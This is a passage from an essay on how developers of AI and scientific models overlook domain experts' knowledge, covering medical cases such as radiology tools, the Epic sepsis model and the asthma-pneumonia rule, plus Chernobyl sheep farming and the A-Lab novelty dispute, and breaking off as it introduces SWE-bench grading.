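Since these studies began, AI companies have started to spend heavily on professional knowledge. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn partly from answers that people write or grade. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), Mercor pays around 30,000 people by the hour to train AI models, including lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths. An article quoted on the blog beSpacific says Mercor's competitor Surge AI advertises that it has Supreme Court litigators.

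Companies that pay such rates evidently think that professionals know something valuable. But they are paying for answers and grades, which doesn't necessarily give professionals a say in what the model is for. According to Rutgers, a study by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol that won an award at a 2026 conference examines a market in which a few annotation firms hire experts as contractors and sell their work to AI laboratories. A lawyer who works through such a firm may never speak to the people who build the model. Wolfe and Dangol also ask what will happen to experts' careers if AI can reproduce their knowledge cheaply.

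Two recent projects describe how they chose their experts. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a test of 1,346 professional tasks, every expert needed at least three years of practical experience. Candidates took an examination, then completed a trial task that a senior specialist reviewed. The project excluded people whose work was weak or inconsistent. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking language models, experts needed relevant education, professional experience and familiarity with language models. Panels of these experts chose examples to show others how to score and wrote guidance for difficult cases.

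These selection procedures are much more careful than those in many of the papers Díaz and Smith reviewed, but they could still exclude useful knowledge. A reviewer who judges every candidate by the same instructions might mistake another hospital's convention for poor work. An experienced midwife who has never used a chatbot would not qualify for the Russian project, though neither rule suggests contempt for a profession.

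*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes one project in closer detail. In the summer of 2025, a researcher spent 12 weeks with three developers at an American university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The domain experts were consultants at the university's teaching centre.

The developers wanted recordings of real consultations, but gave up on this because it might have damaged lecturers' trust in the service. They staged four conversations instead, but the transcripts were too few and took too much work to clean. Then they paid 18 experts to type replies to a simulated lecturer, which produced just over 130 dialogues. These were still too few to train the model, so the developers used them as a pattern for 1,000 artificial dialogues, which they didn't have time to check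 directly.

In three 90-minute workshops, experts also helped write the criteria for judging the chatbot. The team asked experts to rate whole conversations, but the task was so tedious that the developers took it over.

These developers did not think they knew better than the experts. "We are not experts in this domain," said the project manager, who guessed that the team's own criteria would be worth six out of ten and that experts could raise them to nine. Yet the team ended up with more than seven artificial dialogues for every one written by an expert. Some experts were tired of the repetitive work, and some worried about giving away their expertise. The developers may have been more respectful because they knew the researcher was studying them, but they did lack time and data.

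Cost can also determine which questions reach an expert. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a method for labelling large amounts of data in which experts advise only on difficult cases, which the researchers find by looking for disagreement between language models. With a small amount of this advice, the models revised the written labelling rules and did better than with rules that experts had written by hand. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but if every model treats a blank box as a missing entry, the models will agree and the researchers won't consult the nurse about it.

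### Prejudice, incentives, cost and distance

The studies support four explanations for why developers go without experts' knowledge, each with a gap in the evidence.

| Explanation | Best evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice | Developers described field experts as corrupt, lazy or non-compliant | Whether they would have changed their minds after hearing the experts' side |
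| Incentives | The field gives little reward for data work, even when engineers do it | Whether data work has low status because of who usually does it |
| Cost | The chatbot team respected its experts but relied mostly on artificial dialogues | Whether a team would find more money for experts of higher rank |
| Distance | The migraine team and the science centre misjudged people whose lives or work they had not seen | Why developers and experts were working apart |

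Incentives, cost and distance are better supported than prejudice as explanations for why developers neglect what experts know. Developers in several countries and kinds of organisation described these problems or visibly struggled with them, and they would be enough to explain most of the neglect in these studies. Prejudice is plausible in one setting, where developers had power over poorer people who collected data for them. We can't infer from that setting whether a team that builds software for radiologists in a rich country is also prejudiced.

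The explanations can also work together. Suppose a team can afford to consult only one person about a set of nursing charts, and it chooses a doctor. The budget explains why it consulted one person, but not why it chose a doctor. If interviewed later, the team's members would probably mention the budget, and they would be telling the truth.

### An experiment with job titles

None of these researchers randomly varied who gave the advice, so their studies can't separate prejudice from the other explanations. The test sketched earlier, in which developers see the same note under a nurse's or a doctor's name, could be extended to do so.

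Researchers would give each developer a set of nursing charts to prepare for training and a message explaining that a blank box means normal skin. The wording would always be the same, but the sender would be a nurse, a doctor or a data engineer, chosen at random. Each developer would estimate how likely the message was to be correct and then prepare the charts. Nurses know most about nursing charts, so a developer would have no good reason to trust the doctor or the engineer more. A message about drug doses would be a worse choice, because a doctor might deserve more trust on that subject.

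The researchers would vary three other things independently:

- **Cost:** some developers could follow the advice by changing one setting, while others would need two hours.
- **Incentives:** some would earn a bonus for a high score on the recorded answers, and others for agreeing with a specialist who had examined the patients.
- **Distance:** some would first watch a short film of nurses filling in the charts.

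If time were the main obstacle, developers would believe the message but ignore it when it took two hours to follow, whoever had sent it. If incentives were the main obstacle, more developers would follow the message when their bonus depended on the specialist. If the film made the advice more convincing from every sender, that would suggest that distance was an obstacle. If developers were prejudiced against nurses, they would give a lower estimate for the nurse's message, even when the advice was easy to follow and the bonus rewarded the right answer.

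A lower estimate could still be an innocent mistake, so the researchers would then present evidence. Suppose developers initially give the nurse's message a 60% chance of being correct and the doctor's 80%. They then learn that a specialist examined some of the patients with blank boxes and got a result that is nine times as likely if the message is correct as if it is wrong. The odds should rise from 1.5:1 to 13.5:1 (93%) for the nurse's message and from 4:1 to 36:1 (97%) for the doctor's, shrinking the gap from 20 percentage points to 4. If developers moved to 97% for the doctor but only to 65% for the nurse, they would be resisting the evidence because of who sent the message, which is close to Fricker's definition of prejudice.

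The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 70% of developers follow the doctor's advice and 60% follow the nurse's. Researchers would need about 350 developers for each sender to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance. The largest of the interview studies had 68 developers in total.

In real projects, though, an overlooked expert usually sends no message because nobody has asked. To study this, the researchers could give each developer in a separate group either nursing charts or surgical charts, with equally obscure blanks in both. Each developer could pay a small fee to question someone who filled in the charts, or keep the money. If developers questioned nurses as rarely as surgeons, the neglect would have little to do with nurses' standing. If they questioned surgeons much more often, the fee could not explain the difference,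 because it would be the same for both.

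## Does neglect make medical systems misleading?

Patients are affected by whether the finished system misleads the people who use it, whatever the developer's reason for not asking a nurse about a blank box. Researchers have described five ways a missed assumption can enter a medical system: through its labels, the records it learns from, the effects of past treatment, a badly chosen proxy, or the way professionals write. In each case, a system can score well on its developers' tests and still mislead. There is much less evidence of harm to patients. None of the studies below counted deaths or injuries caused by the error, although one measured who missed out on extra care.

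### Labels: five tools in a radiology department

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months watching a large US hospital decide whether to adopt five AI tools for radiology (*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, 2021). They observed 31 meetings and held 22 interviews with the managers responsible, most of whom also worked as radiologists.

The tools' developers mostly reported accuracy as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect tool 1. All five tools had impressive reported figures, but they disappointed the managers when the hospital tried them on its own cases.

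| Tool | Reported accuracy | Developers' labels | Labels in the hospital's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 (a similar measure) | Outlines by one of four experts, which a neuroradiologist revised and approved | One neuroradiologist's outlines |
| Bone age in children | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists' estimates | Average of two radiologists' estimates |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's diagnosis |
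| Urgent chest X-rays | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists' diagnoses | Two radiologists' consensus |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Pathology, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist's diagnosis |

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment by distinguishing know-what, an answer that someone can write down, such as "malignant", from know-how, the practised skill by which experts reach and check their answers. A radiologist who is unsure about a breast lump may compare it with last year's images, order another kind of scan or call a colleague. The label records only the final answer. The ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images, and one manager complained that it left out clinical information that was "so very important".

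The mammogram study, in which the radiologists had not seen patients' earlier images, troubled the managers most. The developers had withheld those images so that people and software would work from the same information, but radiologists regard failing to look at earlier images as malpractice. The tool's reported AUC was 0.11 higher than the radiologists', but if those radiologists also lacked the earlier images, the tool was being compared with people who could not do their job properly.

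Know-how does not explain all five results equally well. The mammogram tool was trained on biopsy results and the ultrasound tool partly on pathology, so neither depended only on a radiologist's opinion. But the hospital tested both tools mainly against the opinion of one radiologist, and one manager said that the software was wrong in many cases and the radiologist in many others. The study is therefore good evidence that a high reported score did not predict a tool's performance at this hospital, but weaker evidence about why.

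The hospital went ahead with three of the tools anyway. One manager thought the existing method of measuring brain tumours was so "horrible" that almost anything would be an improvement. The chest tool only prioritised X-rays for a radiologist, who still made the diagnosis. Before trying it, the managers changed its label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which altered how many cases went to the front of the queue. A developer could not have learned from the X-rays that this hospital did not want to treat those patients as urgent.

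Lebovitz and colleagues did not measure harm to patients, and the hospital discovered the problems before relying on the tools. Knowing how radiologists work would have prevented some of these problems; for example, developers could have included earlier images. But radiologists also disagreed about where a tumour ends, and a developer who knew that would still not know where to mark its edge.

### Language models and disputed labels

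Disagreement between experts can also make a weak system look as good as a doctor. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) use simple probability to explain why in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*.

A test full of disputed cases makes skill hard to distinguish from guessing. Suppose five radiologists examine each X-ray and the majority's answer becomes the label. If they split three to two, a sixth radiologist with similar training has about a 60% chance of matching the label. On 100 such X-rays, the sixth radiologist would average 60 correct answers and have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more. Someone tossing a coin would average 50. If nine in ten radiologists agreed on each X-ray, the sixth radiologist would average 90 and have a 99% chance of scoring at least 80, while the coin-tosser would still average 50.

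Elangovan and colleagues then tested general-purpose AI models, including Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. They compared the models with three other radiologists. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of real cases found with the share of positive answers that were right.

On enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 scored 0.66 overall, close to the radiologists' 0.68, but it was 0.35 behind them on the X-rays where all five labellers had agreed. The results for medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers were similar. Radiologists scored 0.98 on the unanimous cases, and both models trailed by more than 0.22. The models were slightly ahead on the cases that had split the labellers three to two.

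Both models did well at finding cloudy areas in the lungs, scoring about 0.9 when the labellers agreed. Newer models may have closed the gaps on other tasks. Whichever model is tested, a developer who keeps only the majority's label, such as "enlarged heart", loses the record of whether three radiologists agreed or five.

Keeping every radiologist's vote would prevent this error at little cost if the developer had already paid for several opinions. The researchers used archived X-rays, so they did not measure harm, but a hospital that bought a system because of an apparent tie could be misled about the clearest cases, where mistakes are hardest to excuse.

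### Records: why someone ordered the test

A medical record contains what staff chose to measure, usually for a reason. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, showed how informative those choices are. They studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and, for each of 272 laboratory tests, compared how well the value of the result and the timing of the order predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later.

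White blood cell counts are the clearest example. Patients with normal counts often did not live longer than those with abnormal counts, even though an abnormal count can be a sign of infection, leukaemia or other disease.

| White blood cell count | When staff ordered it | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
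| Normal | Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high | At least a year after the last count | 95.3% |

Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and they rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless something worries them. Everyone who works in a hospital knows this, so they don't write it in the record. The figures in the table make no sense without this background assumption.

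The pattern in white cell counts was common. For 233 of the 272 tests, patients who had the test had different odds of survival from those who did not, whatever the result. Agniel and colleagues also built models to predict survival from the timing of each test and from its result. For 174 tests, at least one of these models did better than a prediction from age, sex and race, and timing did better than the result for 118 of those 174 (68%).

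A developer could not fix this with a rule that more testing means worse health. For 22 tests, including cholesterol, having the test was associated with better survival, because doctors order these tests at routine check-ups.

Even sensible data cleaning can go wrong. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients in a severely ill category had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest. A developer who kept only patients with plenty of data would therefore keep mostly sick ones, as the developer in the nursing example did by dropping charts with blank boxes.

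Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models, and their records are now about twenty years old. Some blood levels also vary naturally with the time of day. The researchers don't think developers should discard the timing of tests, since it contains useful information about a doctor's judgement. Whether a system should use it depends on the system's purpose. A researcher who wants to know how ill a group of patients was can use the fact that someone ordered a test at 4 am, but the doctor who ordered it learns nothing from a program that detects the doctor's own concern.

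Some developers now check for this. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* acknowledges that doctors often order tests because they suspect a problem, and it measures how much the pattern of testing contributes to its model's predictions.

### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, so hospitals want early warnings. Epic, which supplies medical records software to many American hospitals, released a sepsis model that scores every patient's risk from 0 to 100 several times an hour. The first version counted antibiotics among its inputs, but a doctor who orders them may already suspect sepsis.

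The labels for Epic's sepsis prediction tool had a similar problem. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers had defined the start of sepsis as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model in 2021, pointed out that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. His team used a definition closer to that of American health authorities and removed alerts that came after a clinician had acted. They measured an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis (67%) while raising alerts for 18% of hospital stays, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

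Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked more closely at timing in 77,582 hospital stays. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (which rises in the blood when organs are short of oxygen) as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis, 85% had such an order before they met the formal definition.

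| Predictions that count | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the definition and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model performed no better than chance. Some of that drop occurred because less information is available early in a hospital stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, by 0.15 rather than 0.09, which suggests that the model depended partly on clinicians' suspicions.

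An Epic spokesperson responded that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefited patients when they used it in different ways, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Such benefits are possible, since an alert might prompt a busy team to finish what one doctor had started, but this would still not be the early warning that hospitals wanted.

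Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and hardly fell when they counted only predictions made before clinicians acted (0.80 to 0.90). Its correct alerts typically came one to seven hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the site, so the worst fault of the first version had largely gone.

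In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found that some of it remained. They ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing clinicians the scores. Excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics did not change the AUC for the sepsis definition the model was trained on, but excluding those made after the first lactate test lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. Another measure of accuracy rose, so the drop may partly reflect a change in which patients remained in the comparison.

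A good AUC can also fail to reflect what a system is like to use. Evaluators usually judge a system by each patient's highest score, but a nurse has to respond to alerts one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at three hospitals, using the second version of the sepsis model without local adjustment. The AUC was 0.86 for whole patients and 0.62 for individual predictions, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often silence repeated alerts for a few hours to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could suppress a later alert when it mattered.

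The labels also still depend on whether clinicians suspected sepsis. All three studies relied mainly on a definition of sepsis that requires orders for both a culture and antibiotics. If nobody noticed a patient's sepsis, the patient would count as not having it, and a correct alert would count as false. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Harm to patients is an inference here. Kamran and colleagues reason that missed cases could delay treatment and that false alarms could lead doctors to overuse antibiotics, but they measured neither effect, and Wong and colleagues did not study deaths. The developers would probably have avoided much of the original error if they had known how clinicians respond to suspected sepsis. Any clinician could have told them that clinicians prescribe antibiotics after they suspect sepsis. The second version's improvement is consistent with this, but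 Epic changed the type of model and allowed local adjustment at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change helped. In August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

### Treatment: why asthma looked safe

Good care can also make a model misleading, because it can make high-risk patients look low-risk in the records. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that said asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They also knew that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did so well that they died less often than other patients.

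Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe this case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They also trained a newer model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, and it learned the same pattern.

To illustrate the error with invented numbers, suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with pneumonia, 100 of whom also have asthma. All the patients with asthma receive intensive care, and 5% of them die. Without it, 20% would die. The other 900 patients receive ordinary care, and 10% of them die.

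| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 900 |
| Deaths in the records | 5 | 90 |
| Risk the model learns | 5% | 10% |
| Risk without intensive care | 20% | 10% |

The model predicts that patients with asthma are half as likely to die as the others. If its developers test it on another 1,000 patients who received the same care, it will correctly predict 5 deaths among those with asthma and 90 among the rest, so no test on such records could expose the problem.

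The hospital then decides to send home every patient whose predicted risk is below 8%. All 100 patients with asthma go home without intensive care, and 20 of them die instead of 5. The model has caused 15 deaths while following its training data exactly. It learned the risk of death for patients with asthma who receive the usual care, whereas the hospital needed to know their risk if it sent them home:

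P(death | asthma, usual care) = 0.05

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 0.20

Asthma would still look protective if the hospital had sent only 70 of the 100 patients with asthma, chosen at random, to intensive care. If a share s of them were chosen this way, the death rate in the records would be 5s + 20(1 − s) per cent, which is below 10% whenever s is more than two-thirds.

Removing asthma from the data would not solve the problem, because the model would then give everyone the average risk of 9.5%, less than half the true risk for a patient with asthma who goes home. Adding data on who received intensive care would not help either, because the records contain no patients with asthma who went without it. The developers would need information from elsewhere, such as a doctor's estimate or data from a hospital with different practices, since a trial that sent these patients home to see what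 happened would be indefensible.

No patients died because of the asthma rule, since the team never used it to treat anyone. The researchers' most accurate model was a neural network with an AUC of 0.86, but they could not see what it had learned and feared that it contained similar mistakes nobody had noticed. They preferred a simpler model that they could read, with an AUC of 0.77. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues built a model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones and graphed the effect of each input, so a doctor could spot and correct a suspicious effect.

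Of the five cases, this one most strongly supports asking an expert, because knowing the assumption did prevent the error. But the doctors could explain the asthma rule only because one of the models contained it in a readable form. Today's large language models do not provide a graph for each input. A tester can still describe the same patient to a language model twice, once with asthma and once without, and ask a doctor whether the change in its advice makes sense.

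A successful warning can similarly distort the records. If a sepsis alert leads to early treatment that prevents serious illness, the alert may look like a false alarm. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that count towards a sepsis diagnosis, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues raise this second possibility, but found that the rate of recorded sepsis stayed about the same at all four sites after the new version was introduced. Dutta and colleagues avoided both problems by hiding the scores.

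### Proxies: cost and need

The extra-care program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used cost as a proxy for need, which would have worked only if equally ill patients cost the same. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

Obermeyer's team had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital, including the program's scores and measures of the patients' health. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the extra care. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

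The developers' test would not have revealed this, because the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Someone had to compare the scores with something other than costs to discover the error.

This study comes closest to measuring harm. It shows that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify, and how many more Black patients would have qualified under a fairer rule. It does not show what happened to the patients who missed out, so any effect on their health is an inference.

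Knowing that cost depends on access as well as illness would have prevented the error, or at least given the developers a reason to check. When Obermeyer's team told the manufacturer, it confirmed the problem in its own national data and worked with them on a better label. But the case doesn't fit well with the view that developers neglect a profession's knowledge, because using cost to represent need was common practice among people who manage healthcare. The developers had probably followed a professional convention, and the convention was flawed, as was the radiologists' grade for knee pain.

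Epic's first sepsis model also depended on a financial proxy, because its developers identified patients with sepsis from billing codes. Singh pointed out that hospitals and departments bill differently. He criticized the definition as imprecise and not clinically meaningful, but did not accuse Epic of an error in its analysis.

Different groups define sepsis for different purposes, so replacing billing codes does not produce a single correct label. Dutta and colleagues applied three definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits.

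| Who mainly uses the definition | Visits with sepsis | AUC of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical researchers and model developers | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Public health authorities tracking sepsis | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Medicare and Medicaid officials judging hospitals' quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |

A hospital could truthfully quote the 0.94 and still mislead a doctor who assumed it referred to the definition used on the ward. That definition counts the fewest cases, so the model also had the most false alarms per real case under it. Developers need to know which definition users have in mind, and can find out only by asking them.

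### Writing conventions: scans that do not exist

Radiologists usually compare a new scan with the patient's earlier ones and write about what has changed. A typical report might describe fluid around a lung as "unchanged" or "improved since the previous study". Report generators draft a report from an image, and developers have often trained them on single images paired with such reports. The generator learns to use these phrases without ever receiving the earlier scans, so it may describe a patient's first X-ray as unchanged.

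Many tests compare the wording of a generated draft with a radiologist's report, so they can reward a generator for guessing whether a finding has changed since an earlier image. In an invented example, a radiologist writes "small left effusion, unchanged" (an effusion is a build-up of fluid). A generator that writes "small left effusion" matches three of the four words. One that adds "unchanged" matches all four, although it has seen only one image and is guessing. The guess could persuade a doctor that the fluid was old and that treatment was not urgent.

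In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) used language models to remove references to earlier scans ("priors") from a large collection of chest X-ray reports, then retrained a report generator on the edited versions. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) instead trained an existing generator to prefer reports without such references. The number of lines that mentioned imaginary scans fell to between about a third and a fifth of its previous level, with no loss of clinical accuracy.

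These studies measured false statements, not harm to patients. A doctor who knew it was a patient's first scan would ignore the word "unchanged", but a doctor covering a busy night shift might not check for earlier scans. Any radiologist could have explained to the developers that "unchanged" refers to an earlier scan, and knowing this would have prevented almost all of the errors.

Deleting the comparisons makes a report truthful but less useful, because the doctor who ordered the scan often wants to know what has changed over time. It also means the system can't compare a scan with earlier ones, which the radiologists in the mammogram study couldn't do either. Other developers have therefore kept the comparisons and given the system earlier scans to base them on. Microsoft's MAIRA-2, a report generator from 2024, can take the previous image and report as inputs along with the new image,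 so it can make comparisons as a radiologist would.

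## Evidence from farming, materials science, software and mathematics

Medicine might be unusually prone to misleading systems, because hospitals keep records for their own purposes and test the sickest people most. Four cases from other fields help show whether the problem extends beyond medicine. The farming case is about a scientific model rather than AI. In the mathematics case, the AI's answers are correct, and the dispute is about what they measure.

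### Sheep farming after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the British hills. Scientists and political leaders said the effects would be negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria, in north-west England, and North Wales, and said the ban would last three weeks. On 24 July it made the ban indefinite. The restrictions eventually covered about 9,800 farms and more than four million sheep, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*. The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012, almost 26 years after the first ban.

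The forecast was reasonable if one accepted its main assumption. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, so the level in their meat halves about every 12 days, as Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains. In May officials had found Cumbrian lamb with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) If the lambs took in no more caesium, then after t days the level would be:

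level = 1,500 × (1/2)^(t/12)

After three weeks this gives about 450, well below the limit. But if the grass keeps supplying caesium, the level falls only towards some floor, F:

level = F + (1,500 − F) × (1/2)^(t/12)

If contamination could not fall below a hypothetical 1,200 becquerels per kilogram, the meat would still contain about 1,290 becquerels per kilogram after three weeks and would never become legal to sell.

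The scientists in effect assumed that F was close to zero, because their model was based on lowland clay, which binds caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile and keeps returning to the grass. The sociologist Brian Wynne reports in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) that scientists had studied peaty soil for physical properties such as erosion, but not for how chemicals move through it.

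Wynne interviewed hill farmers in the area. They did not know the soil chemistry either, so asking them would probably not have corrected the forecast, but they did know about grazing. Officials advised them to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said the extra lambs would reduce it to a desert within days. Overgrazing would also harm the next year's lambs. Some farmers who followed the advice lost compensation because they had not sold their sheep within the prescribed period.

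The clearest example is an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread different amounts on plots of hillside and fenced sheep into each plot to compare the effects. The farmers warned that these sheep were used to roaming open land and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

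Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had warned the government that the contamination would last, but that the physical scientists who dominated the official advisory bodies had ignored them. Wynne left this claim for further research. If the ecologists were right, the people who could have corrected the forecast were other scientists, not farmers.

Judging the scientists by the full 26 years also overstates their mistake. By August 1990 the number of restricted farms in England and Wales had fallen by around 90%. The limit of 1,000 becquerels was itself a proxy for the danger to people who eat lamb. When the Food Standards Agency estimated that danger directly, using surveys from 2010 and 2011, it found that even people who ate a lot of lamb from the restricted areas would receive an average of less than 0.09 millisieverts a year, compared with the usual reference level of 1 millisievert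 for long-term exposure. A similar estimate some years earlier might have freed the remaining farms sooner.

### Were the farmers wronged?

The farmers meet three of Byskov's conditions because they had a stake in the decisions, knew something relevant and lost money when officials ignored it. Prejudice is harder to establish. Wynne argues that the scientists did not recognise the farmers' expertise because farmers passed it on by word of mouth and apprenticeship rather than in documents. That would be close to what Davis calls content-based testimonial injustice, in which hearers discount a kind of contribution rather than a kind of person. The case also resembles Dotson's contributory injustice, since the farmers had the concepts they needed but officials kept using their own.

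Wynne's evidence comes mainly from the farmers, though, and he infers the scientists' reasons. The scientists may have needed fences to compare one plot with another. That would explain the fences, but not why the scientists disregarded a specific warning from the people who knew the animals best.

The farmers were also partly right about the source of the caesium, on which officials contradicted them. Many suspected that it came from Sellafield, a nuclear site on the nearby coast, where the authorities had kept details of a serious fire in 1957 secret. Scientists replied that they could identify the source from the ratio of two forms of caesium, which was about two to one in Chernobyl fallout and ten to one in older material from Sellafield. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Farmers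 had also seen how uncertain the measurements were. One watched an inspector test a flock in which 13 or 14 sheep failed, then retest those sheep and get the number down to three.

In *Virtual diversity*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) doubt that ending the injustice would have been enough to correct the errors. They imagine a Britain in which sheep farmers have high status and their children are as likely as anyone's to become scientists. Sheep farmers and experts on radioactivity are both small groups, so there would still be almost no chance that any of the few scientists who worked on this problem came from a sheep farm. Some of those scientists would still have had to spend time with farmers and learn how hill farming works, although respect for the farmers might have made them more willing to do so.

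### The A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

In November 2023 a team that included the materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder announced an automated laboratory called the A-Lab. Software planned how to make each compound, robots carried out the experiments, and software interpreted the results. According to the original abstract, as listed by the literature service QxMD, the A-Lab made 41 novel compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days.

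To identify a powder, chemists shine X-rays at it and record the scattering pattern. They then propose an arrangement of atoms, calculate the pattern it would produce and compare the two. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected that the arrangements proposed by the A-Lab's software did not match the measured patterns. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports his view that the work failed to meet basic standards of evidence for identifying a new material and so did not support the claim of 41 new compounds. Palgrave and other chemists published a reanalysis in *PRX Energy* in March 2024 (Leeman et al., 2024).

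Ceder had already replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the results. Chemistry World quotes him as having "no doubt" that a human could analyse the samples better. He wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, not to match the best or even the average human.

In 2026 the team published an *Author Correction* in *Nature*, acknowledging that readers could misinterpret its claims of novelty because "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The team removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and so was not new even to the platform. It analysed the X-ray patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirming the software's conclusion for 36 and finding the evidence inconclusive for 4. The corrected title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*,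 no longer contains the word "novel".

The missed assumption was therefore about the word "novel", which to a chemist describes a compound that nobody has reported before. Leeman and colleagues point out that the main catalogue of known inorganic crystals grows slowly because finding new ones is tedious. Anyone who knew this and read "41 novel compounds" would have believed that the A-Lab had done something extraordinary. The correction gives no count of compounds that were new to science.

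It is still less clear whether the software also misidentified the compounds. If the team's own reanalysis is correct, the software was right at least 90% of the time, much more often than the critics' objections suggested. Reviewers for *Nature* assessed that reanalysis, but the team had an interest in the result, so a new analysis by chemists on neither side would be more convincing.

Nothing in the dispute suggests an epistemic injustice. The A-Lab's developers included materials scientists, so they were not outsiders who looked down on the field. Its critics published their objections, Ceder answered within weeks, and *Nature* thanked the people who raised the concerns. Chemists who had first made any of the compounds could complain that the announcement denied them credit, but a misunderstanding about the word "new" is enough to explain the lack of credit. The correction did not come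 until 2026, and by then many people had probably read only the original claim.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers propose changes to open-source software by submitting a "pull request". The project's maintainers, who are responsible for the software, decide whether to accept it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming, uses 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An automated grader runs tests on the AI's code and marks the problem solved if the code passes.

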